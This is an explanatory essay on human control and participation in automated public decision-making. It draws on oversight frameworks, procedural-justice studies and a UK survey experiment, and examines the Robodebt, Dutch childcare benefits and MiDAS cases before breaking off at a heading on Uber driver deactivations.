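# Human control and participation in automated decision-making

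## Automated decisions and the points where people can control them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a loan or a job interview, or who may go on working through a delivery platform. Some of this software learns patterns from past cases, and some only applies rules that a programmer wrote. An automated decision is one that software makes alone, or that a human adopts from software without really examining it. Legal definitions differ, but there is a practical reason to include the second case. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, argues that if an official accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, a habit known as automation bias, the process is in effect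 automated.

Early designers saw little use for a human in automated decision-making. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) describes how the makers of MYCIN and DENDRAL, expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s, turned specialists' knowledge into formal rules that could run without supervision. Designers changed their minds after public failures, such as the discovery that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the American justice system, produced racially biased results. Several laws and frameworks now require human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that a person monitors the system, judges its outputs and can intervene. The requirement doesn't settle who that person is or how much of the outcome they can change.

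In this invented example, a city decides 10,000 benefit applications a year. Software recommends granting or refusing each one, and a caseworker confirms or changes the recommendation. Five hundred of the recommendations are wrong, and 250 of these are wrongful refusals, which are recommendations to refuse someone who is entitled to the benefit. One such applicant is a woman whose tax record still shows wages from a job she has lost. She is the affected person, the person the decision is about. The city is the deployer, the public body or company that uses the system to make decisions about people. The caseworker is the reviewer, who checks the system's output and may depart from it. Such a departure is an override.

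### One application from start to finish

The woman's chances depend in part on the city's decision, made before she applied, to use software at all. The council and the head of the benefits department made that decision, and voters could have influenced it if they had heard of the plan in time. If the city bought the system, some of the power went to the seller. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the EU AI Act's distinction between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. A deployer can usually decline to use a system, but it may well need the provider's help to alter one.

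People also control the software through the choice of rules and data. The legislature has fixed the conditions for the benefit, but officials and programmers still decide which records the software reads, how old a record may be, and which of two conflicting records counts. Suppose they rank the tax record above the applicant's own statement. The software will then recommend refusing the woman, along with others who have recently lost a job. If officials reversed the ranking, the recommendation would change for the whole group. Caseworkers have no say in this unless the department asks them. Applicants have a say only where the city has arranged for participation, which lets affected people share in deciding whether to build a system, what it does and whether to keep it. The EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives and affected communities this kind of role in design and deployment.

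When the woman applies, the software produces a recommendation from her data without human involvement. People can affect this step only through arrangements they made earlier. For example, a designer can program the system to stop and pass a case to a human when the records conflict. In a nearly identical example, the EDPS says that a welfare system should alert an operator and, where necessary, transfer control when income records conflict with the declared income. It also warns that handovers don't necessarily happen by themselves, since a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway. By the time a caseworker reads the recommendation to refuse, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them, which narrows the question he is judging.

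The caseworker's check is the last chance for anyone in the city administration to correct the recommendation before it takes effect. How much he can do depends on things other people decide. Wagner and colleagues ask which options the reviewer has, what data he sees, whether he has enough time, and what accountability and liability he has for his decision. The caseworker has what he needs to override the refusal if the woman's dismissal letter is on the screen and he has ten minutes to read it, but if he sees only a score and has a long queue, he has little reason to do anything but confirm the refusal.

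The notice to the applicant does not change the outcome by itself, but her chance of changing it depends on the notice. The EDPS observes that people do not always know that software took part in a decision about them, and it expects deployers to explain decisions well enough for the person to understand, review and challenge them. If the letter gives "income above the limit" as the reason and the tax record as the source, the applicant can work out which document to send, whereas she would have to guess if it gave only the refusal.

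If she objects, she acts directly on the outcome for the first time. Contestability means that the person affected by a decision can challenge it and get it changed. The woman can start that process, but a second official, a tribunal or a court decides the result. Her objection also gives the city information that it would otherwise lack. In a robot's control loop, signals return to the point they started from. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that decision systems have no such return path by default. If an applicant accepts a wrongful refusal without objecting, the city's files look as though the software was right.

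The department, the council and sometimes a regulator or a court can also decide whether to keep the system, restrict it or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in which a governance committee limits an AI tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has gone wrong. The city could likewise stop using its software for applicants who have just lost a job and decide those cases by hand. Whether it could give up the software altogether depends on reversibility, the deployer's ability to stop using a system and still do the work. A department that has let its experienced caseworkers go may have the formal power to stop the system but too few people who can do the work without it.

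### Who holds the control

Affected people, reviewers, deployers and the public each have some control over different parts of this path. A caseworker or an applicant can change one decision. The department and its supplier can change a whole class of decisions, though mostly before the woman applies or after the city has refused her. The public can change the terms everyone else works under through elections, legislatures and courts, but usually too slowly to help a particular applicant.

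More control for one group can mean less for another. When a legislature replaces a caseworker's discretion with a fixed rule applied by software, influence over the benefit shifts from the caseworker to the public. Applicants whose circumstances fit the rule badly also lose influence, because the caseworker can no longer make an exception for them.

Giving the reviewer more power does not necessarily help the applicant. The EDPS reports experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Because reviewers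 work for the deployer, their power to override a decision is a poor substitute for giving applicants some power themselves.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, some rights to information and explanation apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Wilson and colleagues argue that a human role can take a decision outside that protection, leaving the applicant with fewer rights than if the software had decided alone. They also remark that the phrase "in the loop" rarely refers to the people a decision is about.

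Human oversight can also disadvantage the reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Even overseers with real authority may each leave the matter to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they documented the roles in a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

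### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually describe the human's position in relation to a loop, a metaphor from control engineering. A human in the loop approves each case. A human on the loop watches the system at work and intervenes when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results.

Baum and Laux distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by what happens if the human does nothing. In the loop, the human acts as a gate, and the system can't produce a decision without their contribution. On the loop, the human acts as a switch that can prevent or modify the output, which otherwise takes effect. The city's caseworker is in the loop if no refusal goes out until he signs it. If refusals go out after two days unless he objects, he is on the loop, even though his screen may look the same. A well-known scale of automation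 levels puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, which Baum and Laux think hides a difference in kind. If half the office is ill, applications pile up when caseworkers are in the loop, but wrongful refusals go out unread when they are on it.

Putting a person in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee that they think about the decisions. A caseworker who signs everything is still in the loop, because decisions need his signature. But on Baum and Laux's account he is not overseeing the system, because an overseer must be prepared to monitor it and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They conclude that a well-run arrangement on the loop may protect people better than routine sign-off. However, it is difficult for a person on the loop to stay alert to a process in which he takes no active part.

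Shepherdson (2026), in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, gives three examples of people over the loop: a committee that reviews risky uses before deployment, auditors who check whether controls work, and senior leaders who decide whether to expand, restrict, pause or retire a system. His scheme is a practitioner's, as he runs a firm that trains compliance staff. Baum and Laux do not use the term, but two forms of corrective control in their taxonomy are close to it: setting limits in advance, and periodically reviewing logs or audits after decisions have taken effect. Both change only future decisions. If a quarterly audit showed that the software refuses too many people who have just lost a job, the city might write a better rule, but the woman it refused in the first month would still have no money unless somebody reopened her case.

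An office that wants to correct both individual decisions and their causes therefore needs people in more than one position. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which someone studies aggregate results and can redesign or retrain the system; and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. People in one layer can report problems to another. A caseworker who keeps seeing recommendations based on outdated tax records can override each one, but only a colleague who can change the rule can prevent more of them.

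Usage varies, so readers have to check what each document means by these terms. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one supervisory role, and adds "out of the loop" for systems that no human can override. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list "human-in-command" as their third approach. According to *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022), that term covers oversight of the overall system, including the ability to decide when and how to use it. It is therefore close to "over the loop" in the sense above.

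Choosing between these positions is a form of control, and the choice normally belongs to the deployer. The PDPC advises organisations to weigh the probability and severity of harm, and suggests that they may also consider whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether a human role is feasible. On this basis, an online shop can leave humans out of its food recommendations, since a customer who dislikes a suggestion can ignore it. A benefit office applying the same method would have to count a month without income as severe harm. Under the PDPC's scheme, the people affected can give feedback but have no part in deciding the level of human involvement.

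### Perceived and actual control

Perceived control is how much people feel they can affect a decision, while actual control is how much the outcome would change if a person's judgement or objection were different. A survey can measure perceived control, but measuring actual control requires comparing outcomes, for instance between similar applications where the applicant did and did not object.

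People can believe they have some control over an automated decision when they have none. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. A job seeker who knew this could reasonably expect that talking frankly with an adviser might lead to a different category. But the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and where overrides were prohibited, talking to the adviser could not change the category.

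People can also have control without believing they do. The EDPS notes that operators who can override a system may still hold back for fear of the consequences if it later proves right, which it describes as a lack of perceived agency. Suppose the invented city gives its caseworkers full authority and every override they enter stands. A caseworker who doubts the decision to refuse the woman money could get it for her by recording his doubt, but he lets the refusal go out because he does not believe the decision is really his. Reassurance from his manager might change that, whereas the same reassurance to a Polish job seeker would only have strengthened a false belief.

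## Why people feel they lose control

Many people feel they lose control when a government hands decisions to software, even when they expect it to do the work well. Principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation, offers one explanation. In this theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent. Because the agent usually knows more about the work, the principal may struggle to tell whether the agent is doing what the principal wanted, and to take the task back.

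Democratic government already depends on a chain of delegation from voters to a legislature, then to a department, and then to its caseworkers. Software makes the chain longer. *New development principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* identifies three relationships in which using AI can cause the work to differ from what the principal, the party delegating it, wanted: between a person and the AI system they use, between senior officials and junior officials who use AI, and between a government and the private firm that builds the system.

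All three exist in the invented city. The caseworker relies on the software's reading of the records. The head of department can't easily tell the caseworker's judgement from the software's recommendation, and the city needs the seller's help to change the program. The woman whose benefit the city wrongly refused is a principal when she votes, but when she applies for money she depends on everyone further down the chain.

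### Opacity, dependency and lack of challenge

Principal-agent theory suggests three reasons why people might object to this kind of delegation. One is opacity. Voters and officials can't supervise a system if they can't assess how it reaches its results, and even trained administrators find complex models hard to interpret. A caseworker who can't see that an old tax record outweighed the woman's own statement has little reason to doubt the recommendation to refuse her.

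Another reason is dependency, which makes delegation hard to reverse. Each year without experienced staff makes it harder to return to the old procedure, until the principal still has the right to dismiss the agent but in practice cannot do so.

People may also fear that nobody can successfully challenge the system's decisions. Democracies normally let citizens correct officials through appeals, courts and oversight bodies. These can formally exist after a government introduces AI but correct very little, because the people who handle complaints lack time or trust the software too much.

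A government could overlook all three problems in the early years, when the most visible effects of AI are shorter waiting times and lower costs. If this success led to wider use, the public might become more aware of the problems, and support might fall. Researchers can test part of this prediction by telling people about the problems now.

### A survey experiment in the United Kingdom

Researchers tried this with 1,198 people in the UK, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Each participant read three short scenarios, in random order, about how the country handles tax returns, applications for welfare benefits, and decisions on bail. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario and assigned them at random. In one version, officials or judges do the work, with the delays and mistakes this involves. In another, an AI system does much of it, and the text mentions only benefits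 such as speed, consistency and lower costs. The other three repeat these benefits and add a passage on dependency, lack of challenge or opacity.

After each scenario, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two statements measured trust in government. Two others measured perceived loss of control: that the country is losing control over important government decisions, and that "anonymous forces" beyond the participant's control decide matters that affect their life. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis method before collecting the data.

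| Version of the scenario | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officials or judges do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and lack of challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

In the most surprising result, shown in the second row, participants who read only good things about AI trusted the government more but also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48). Trust can therefore rise while perceived control falls, and a government that measured only trust would have missed these reservations.

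The researchers suggest that people find AI impersonal and alien however well it works. A simpler possible explanation is that participants reasonably inferred they would have fewer people to talk to if something went wrong, because the scenario describes a system that has taken over work from officials. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The effect also varied by scenario. Describing AI's benefits clearly increased perceived loss of control in the tax scenario, by 0.35 points, and in the bail scenario, by 0.43. In the welfare scenario the increase was 0.23, and its confidence interval just included zero. Participants in that scenario were told that AI would cut a wait of several weeks to a few days, and they may have thought that being paid sooner gives an applicant who is short of money some control over their life.

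Mentioning a risk had a much larger effect than mentioning AI alone. With officials in charge, 45.4% of ratings of lost control were above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 81.6% when participants read about dependency. Depending on which risk they read about, 65.6% to 70.5% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. In a separate test with 301 people, the researchers checked whether the passages conveyed their intended message. Those who read about lack of challenge, for example, agreed less that they could effectively contest an unfair decision by the state.

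### What the experiment can and cannot show

The scenarios tell participants that the risks have come true. In the dependency version of the tax scenario, the authority has laid off its human auditors and can no longer find the cause of systematic errors. Participants who then say the country is losing control are drawing a sensible conclusion from what they read. The experiment measures how people react to such a situation, but it can't show how often real governments face one or how much control anyone has lost.

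The three risks are also hard to separate. The tax and welfare passages on lack of challenge mention staff cuts, which are also part of the dependency risk, and describe overloaded officials who approve most of the AI's decisions without checking them. This overlap may partly explain why the three passages produced almost the same perceived loss of control. The tax passage also says that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions. Participants then rated a similarly worded statement about anonymous forces, so some of the measured effect may come from the shared wording.

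It would have helped if some participants had read about a human office that refuses to give reasons, cannot function without one contractor and ignores complaints. People might feel just as powerless dealing with such an office, in which case the remedy would be better administration, with or without AI. The increase in the benefits-only version suggests that AI itself contributes something, but that increase was less than a third of the one seen when participants also read about a risk.

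The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that Prolific's panel is not a probability sample, although they matched it to the UK population by age, sex and political affiliation. They also asked about government in general, and a person can feel that the country is losing control over its institutions but still expect to win an appeal against their own tax bill.

### Why people want to be heard

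Principal-agent theory treats control as a means of getting the right result. Research on courts found that people also want a say for other reasons. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a party to a dispute might have. Decision control is the ability to shape the outcome directly, for instance by rejecting a settlement. Process control is the ability to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the research that followed, MacCoun (2005) describes how common procedures divide the two kinds of control.

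| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial, in its ideal form | The parties | The judge or jury |
| Inquiry by an autocratic official, in its ideal form | The official | The official |

An applicant for a benefit has never had decision control, since the law and the office decide who qualifies. She may have had some process control, because she could bring her papers to a caseworker and explain them. The city's software takes much of this away if it selects the records itself and ranks a tax file above her statement. She may feel a real loss even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworker did.

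Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and compare ways of resolving them. A strong majority thought the fairest was the adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their cases and somebody else decides. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries whose courts use inquisitorial procedures, so familiarity alone doesn't explain it. But MacCoun reports that people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between the adversarial procedure and mediation.

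People also act on their wish for a hearing. In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to ease the load on its courts by sending car negligence cases worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. The parties got a simple hearing and could reject the decision. Officials expected cases to finish sooner, but the cases took longer. Few of them would have gone to trial anyway, and the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. According to MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, arbitration gave people a cheap way to present their case, which a private settlement did not. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

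In a study of arbitration in US federal courts in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an award were also more closely associated with how fair they thought the procedure was than with the size of the award. The standardised coefficients, which put the two associations on a common scale, were 0.47 for perceived fairness and 0.20 for award size. The study did not randomly assign litigants to fair or unfair hearings, so its results are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, although MacCoun notes that laboratory and field studies have largely agreed.

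Outcomes still matter. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports that the fairness of an outcome has more influence on how satisfied people are with it, while the fairness of the procedure has more influence on what they think of the institution. The woman would be unhappy about losing her benefit however fair the hearing, but whether she also lost faith in the city would depend more on how it had treated her.

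### Being heard without being able to change anything

People might value a hearing because it improves their chances of a good outcome, or because it shows that the authority takes them seriously. If they cared only about their chances, a form for objecting to an automated decision would stop satisfying them once they learned that nobody read it. If they also want recognition, a deployer could make them feel better without giving them any influence over the decision.

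Several experiments suggest that people want more than influence. In *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness*, researchers led 119 students to believe that they were in conflict with another participant. Students who had more say over the content of the hearing judged it fairer, whether or not the decision bound them. Having this say, known as process control, therefore had a value of its own, although the students could still hope to persuade the person who decided.

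In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work goal before the experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change the goal, and gave the rest no chance to comment. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than did those who could not comment at all.

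The opportunity to speak may make a procedure seem fair even to people who don't use it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 students, *Action or opportunity* found that having this opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, whereas actually speaking did not. A right to object could similarly reassure applicants even if few of them ever used it. That reassurance has some value, but it isn't evidence that the office is correcting wrongful refusals.

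MacCoun concludes from this research that people's wish for voice and respect helps authorities govern with consent, but also leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation. A polite procedure can make people more willing to accept a bad decision, and an authority may find it easier to make its procedures more polite than to improve its decisions.

Researchers can check for this by measuring actual control separately. Suppose the invented city corrects 5 of every 100 wrongful refusals on its own initiative, and 30 of every 100 when the applicant objects. If the two groups have similar cases, objecting raises the chance of a correction by 25 percentage points. If nobody reads the objections, the difference would be zero, even though applicants who filled in the form might say in a survey that they felt heard.

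A deployer who only pretends to consider applicants' input can also lose their trust if they find out. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites earlier work on human decision-makers, in which people trusted a decision-maker more when they thought their input had been considered, but less when they saw that it had not.

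### Letting people adjust an algorithm

Much of the research on control over algorithms concerns the people who use them rather than the people they decide about. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let participants choose whether to rely on an imperfect algorithm when making forecasts. Participants were considerably more willing to use it if they could modify its forecasts, and the size of the modification allowed made little difference. Sele and Chugunova likewise found that advice is more popular when people can adjust it.

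These participants had some actual control, because their changes altered the forecast. But how much control they had hardly affected their choice, so the popularity of an adjustable system is weak evidence of how much its users can change. Users' satisfaction also doesn't help the people being assessed. A caseworker who can move an applicant's score by a few points may be happier with the software, but an applicant whose score is far below the threshold is still refused.

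Honeycutt and colleagues tested a form of user control that had no effect. They asked 107 people to review 90 images in which a system had supposedly detected human faces. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes around faces. The researchers told some members of each group that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and inserted a 45-second pause for the supposed update. In fact, everyone saw the same prepared results, 80% of which were correct in every round.

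On average, participants who had heard about the updates mildly agreed that the system was using their feedback correctly, with a rating of 4.71 out of 7. A message and a delay alone could therefore lead people to believe they had influence. But this belief had no significant effect on their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. The experiment didn't measure whether participants felt in control, so it's unknown whether the false updates improved that feeling.

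Participants who corrected the system's mistakes by redrawing the boxes had a more negative view of how it had changed over the three rounds than those who only marked results as right or wrong. An earlier version of the experiment had also linked this kind of correction to lower trust, but the larger version found no significant difference. The researchers think that correcting an obvious error makes people remember it.

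They then used a task with more room for opinion, in which a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and participants could change its list of the most relevant words. Giving feedback no longer lowered participants' opinion of the system. Every group thought it had become more accurate, although it had not. The experiments show that people are bad at judging whether their feedback has changed a system, since participants saw decline in one task and improvement in the other when neither system had changed. To find out whether feedback works, a deployer has to compare the system's outputs before and after it.

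### Explanations and human intervention

Studies of affected people more often measure perceived fairness than perceived control. The two are related, as the research on voice suggests, but someone can consider a decision fair without believing that they could have influenced it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and reports that most studies find people regard human decision-makers as fairer than algorithms. The main reasons people give are that they think a human is easier to persuade and expect a human to consider circumstances that cannot be expressed in numbers.

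Both reasons are beliefs about how much control people actually have, and either can be wrong in a particular office, as happened in the Polish employment offices where managers prohibited overrides.

Adding a human to an algorithm has had less consistent effects than replacing the algorithm with a human. In a 2023 study, Yurrita and colleagues compared a fully automated process with one in which a human supervised the cases where the system's confidence was low. They found no significant difference in perceived fairness. Wang and colleagues had earlier found none when a human supervised every decision. In the 2023 study, however, explanations improved people's view of the information they had received, which was associated with a better view of the process as a whole. The chance to contest a decision also improved people's view of the procedure.

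The 2025 study looked more closely at who makes the decision. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. They then showed 223 participants versions of a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The versions varied in whether the software decided alone or with a human, followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and used public or non-public data.

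Participants rated the decision-maker's ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the people it affects) and integrity (adherence to principles that those people accept). They rated the human and the software together higher on ability and benevolence than the software alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested the same for integrity. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect by themselves. Ratings of ability and integrity predicted how fair participants thought the process was.

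The human in this experiment existed only in the scenario, so participants were judging the idea of human involvement. For real cases, Yurrita and colleagues advise public agencies to organise work so that officials can intervene effectively. Their 2023 and 2025 results differ, which may also mean that people respond to the role they imagine the human playing. If so, a notice that merely mentions human involvement could mislead people about how thoroughly anyone had examined their case.

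In their exploratory analysis, participants who agreed with the policy on holiday rentals also tended to think that the decision-maker had more integrity, and therefore that the process was fairer. Some dissatisfaction may thus come from disagreement with the policy itself. A landlord who opposes it might resent a decision however carefully an inspector had reviewed it, because he wants to influence the rule.

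Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, describe an experiment with five kinds of written explanation. The explanations generally improved people's understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the kind of explanation. An office that asks only successful applicants about its letters will probably get positive answers. It would learn more by checking whether people it had wrongly refused could work out from the letter what to send.

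### How the feeling affects actual control

People who believe they have no influence may stop trying to use the influence they have. In *Action or opportunity*, students were more likely to speak up if they expected it to make a difference, and if they were confident in their ability to do so. The woman whose benefit the city refused might well win at the tribunal, but if she thinks objecting is pointless and throws the letter away, she will go without the benefit just as if she had no control over the decision.

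Something similar may happen in politics. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that the more strongly people believed AI displaces human labour, the less satisfied they were with democracy and the less they took part in political debates about future technology. The researchers describe the link as causal, and found it even though AI had so far had only a limited effect on the labour market. The research was about jobs, not decisions about individuals, but if believing that AI decides who gets a benefit discouraged people in the same way, those with most reason to object to a city's plans would be the least likely to attend the council meeting about them.

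How much automation people say they want also depends on how much they think they already have. In the UK experiment, 45.4% of participants who read about officials doing the work wanted the state to use more AI. Among those who read about an AI system that already brought benefits, only 23% did, even though that version mentioned no risks. Some may have felt that the scenario already included as much AI as they wanted. A city that found strong support for automation before introducing its software would therefore need to ask again afterwards.

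Most of this evidence comes from Europe and North America. Rasel and colleagues designed their survey for university students in Bangladesh because research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on Western countries. Their questions cover the transparency, customisation and control that students expect from services such as ride-sharing apps and AI assistants. People can leave most such services if they dislike how they are treated. But Yurrita and colleagues point out that people usually have no alternative to a public authority, so someone who feels powerless when applying for benefits can't apply elsewhere.

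## Where control was lost in practice

The scenarios in the UK experiment were invented, but inquiries, courts and regulators have examined real systems that left people with little control over decisions about them. Four well-documented examples are Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal; MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud; and the software Uber used to deactivate drivers' accounts. All four became known because something went wrong, so they can show how people lose control but not how often.

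| Case | What the software did | People affected | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Estimated fortnightly income and raised debts | About 433,000 | None for the whole scheme |
| Dutch childcare benefits, mainly the 2010s | Chose which applications officials should check | Tens of thousands of parents | None for the risk model |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Decided that claimants had committed fraud | About 40,000 findings by software alone | 85% to 93%, depending on the review |
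| Uber, 2018–2022 | Blocked drivers' accounts | No official count | None published |

### Robodebt

Robodebt grew out of a check by Australia's Department of Human Services, which compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Before 2015, the department selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay details. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later investigated Robodebt, which replaced this procedure. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

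The new scheme was meant to deal with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. But Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

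Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread her A$13,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights and count A$500 of income in each fortnight when she had earned nothing. If the benefit started to fall once her income passed, say, A$200 a fortnight, she would appear to owe money for every fortnight she had received the benefit.

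She had to learn of the mistake before she could correct it. The department wrote to addresses that could be years old, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people contacted it. It also left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's total, which was correct for the year, without being warned that the department would average it. The debt notices that followed didn't explain the calculation.

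The department also reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to disprove debts that its officers no longer had to establish. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Anyone who could not disprove a debt could also face a 10% penalty. According to the Commission, by 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

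Some people won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department carried out the tribunal's orders in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions. A recipient who appealed could therefore have real control over her own debt, but her success did not help the next person with the same complaint. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they involve significant conclusions of law.

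Several people who could have stopped the scheme had the necessary information. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of calculating payments would stay the same. In early 2017, newspapers carried many stories about wrong debts, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Outside solicitors drafted advice against averaging in August 2018, but the government never had them finish it. Ministers abandoned the practice in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt.

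The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the Royal Commission, gives a slightly different total of A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A debt based on averaging had no lawful basis even when the person had received too much, as some had. The government cancelled the debts without working out the correct amount in each case, so these figures are not an error rate, and nobody knows how many debts were wrong or by how much.

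### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials were more closely involved, and much of the harm came from the law itself. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the entire allowance for the year. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid the last €100 of its share could have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

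Software influenced which families officials examined. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who wasn't told why they had scored high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

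Without those reasons, the official's review was a weak check. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 such families and criticised the authority for stopping their allowance without proper grounds and leaving them waiting for a decision on their objections.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected. More than 60,000 later applied for compensation, and the state has recognised tens of thousands of them as victims.

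It is hard to say how many of the families would have escaped without the model. Some came under suspicion through investigations of agencies, and any official who checked a file by hand would have applied the same all-or-nothing rule. But the model made some families, particularly those without Dutch nationality, more likely to face that rule, so it contributed to the unfairness even where an official signed the decision.

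### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in October 2013, compared claimants' records with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that the software also spread their earnings over weeks they had not worked, much as Robodebt did.

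The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, often after the deadline to appeal had passed.

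Two records can disagree for many reasons, including a typing error by the employer. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of intent. When the agency first reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, it reversed 93% of them. In a fuller review of 40,195 such findings, 85% were wrong, as Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

The fuller review also covered 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of these were wrong. That is roughly half the error rate of the findings made without staff, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the difference. Even if it does, a procedure that falsely accuses people of fraud in 44% of its findings isn't working. Staff received their cases from MiDAS and worked under the same rules, which limited how much they could help.

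The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state later agreed to pay $20 million. For most of those affected, this remedy came at least seven years after they were accused.

### Uber's driver deactivations

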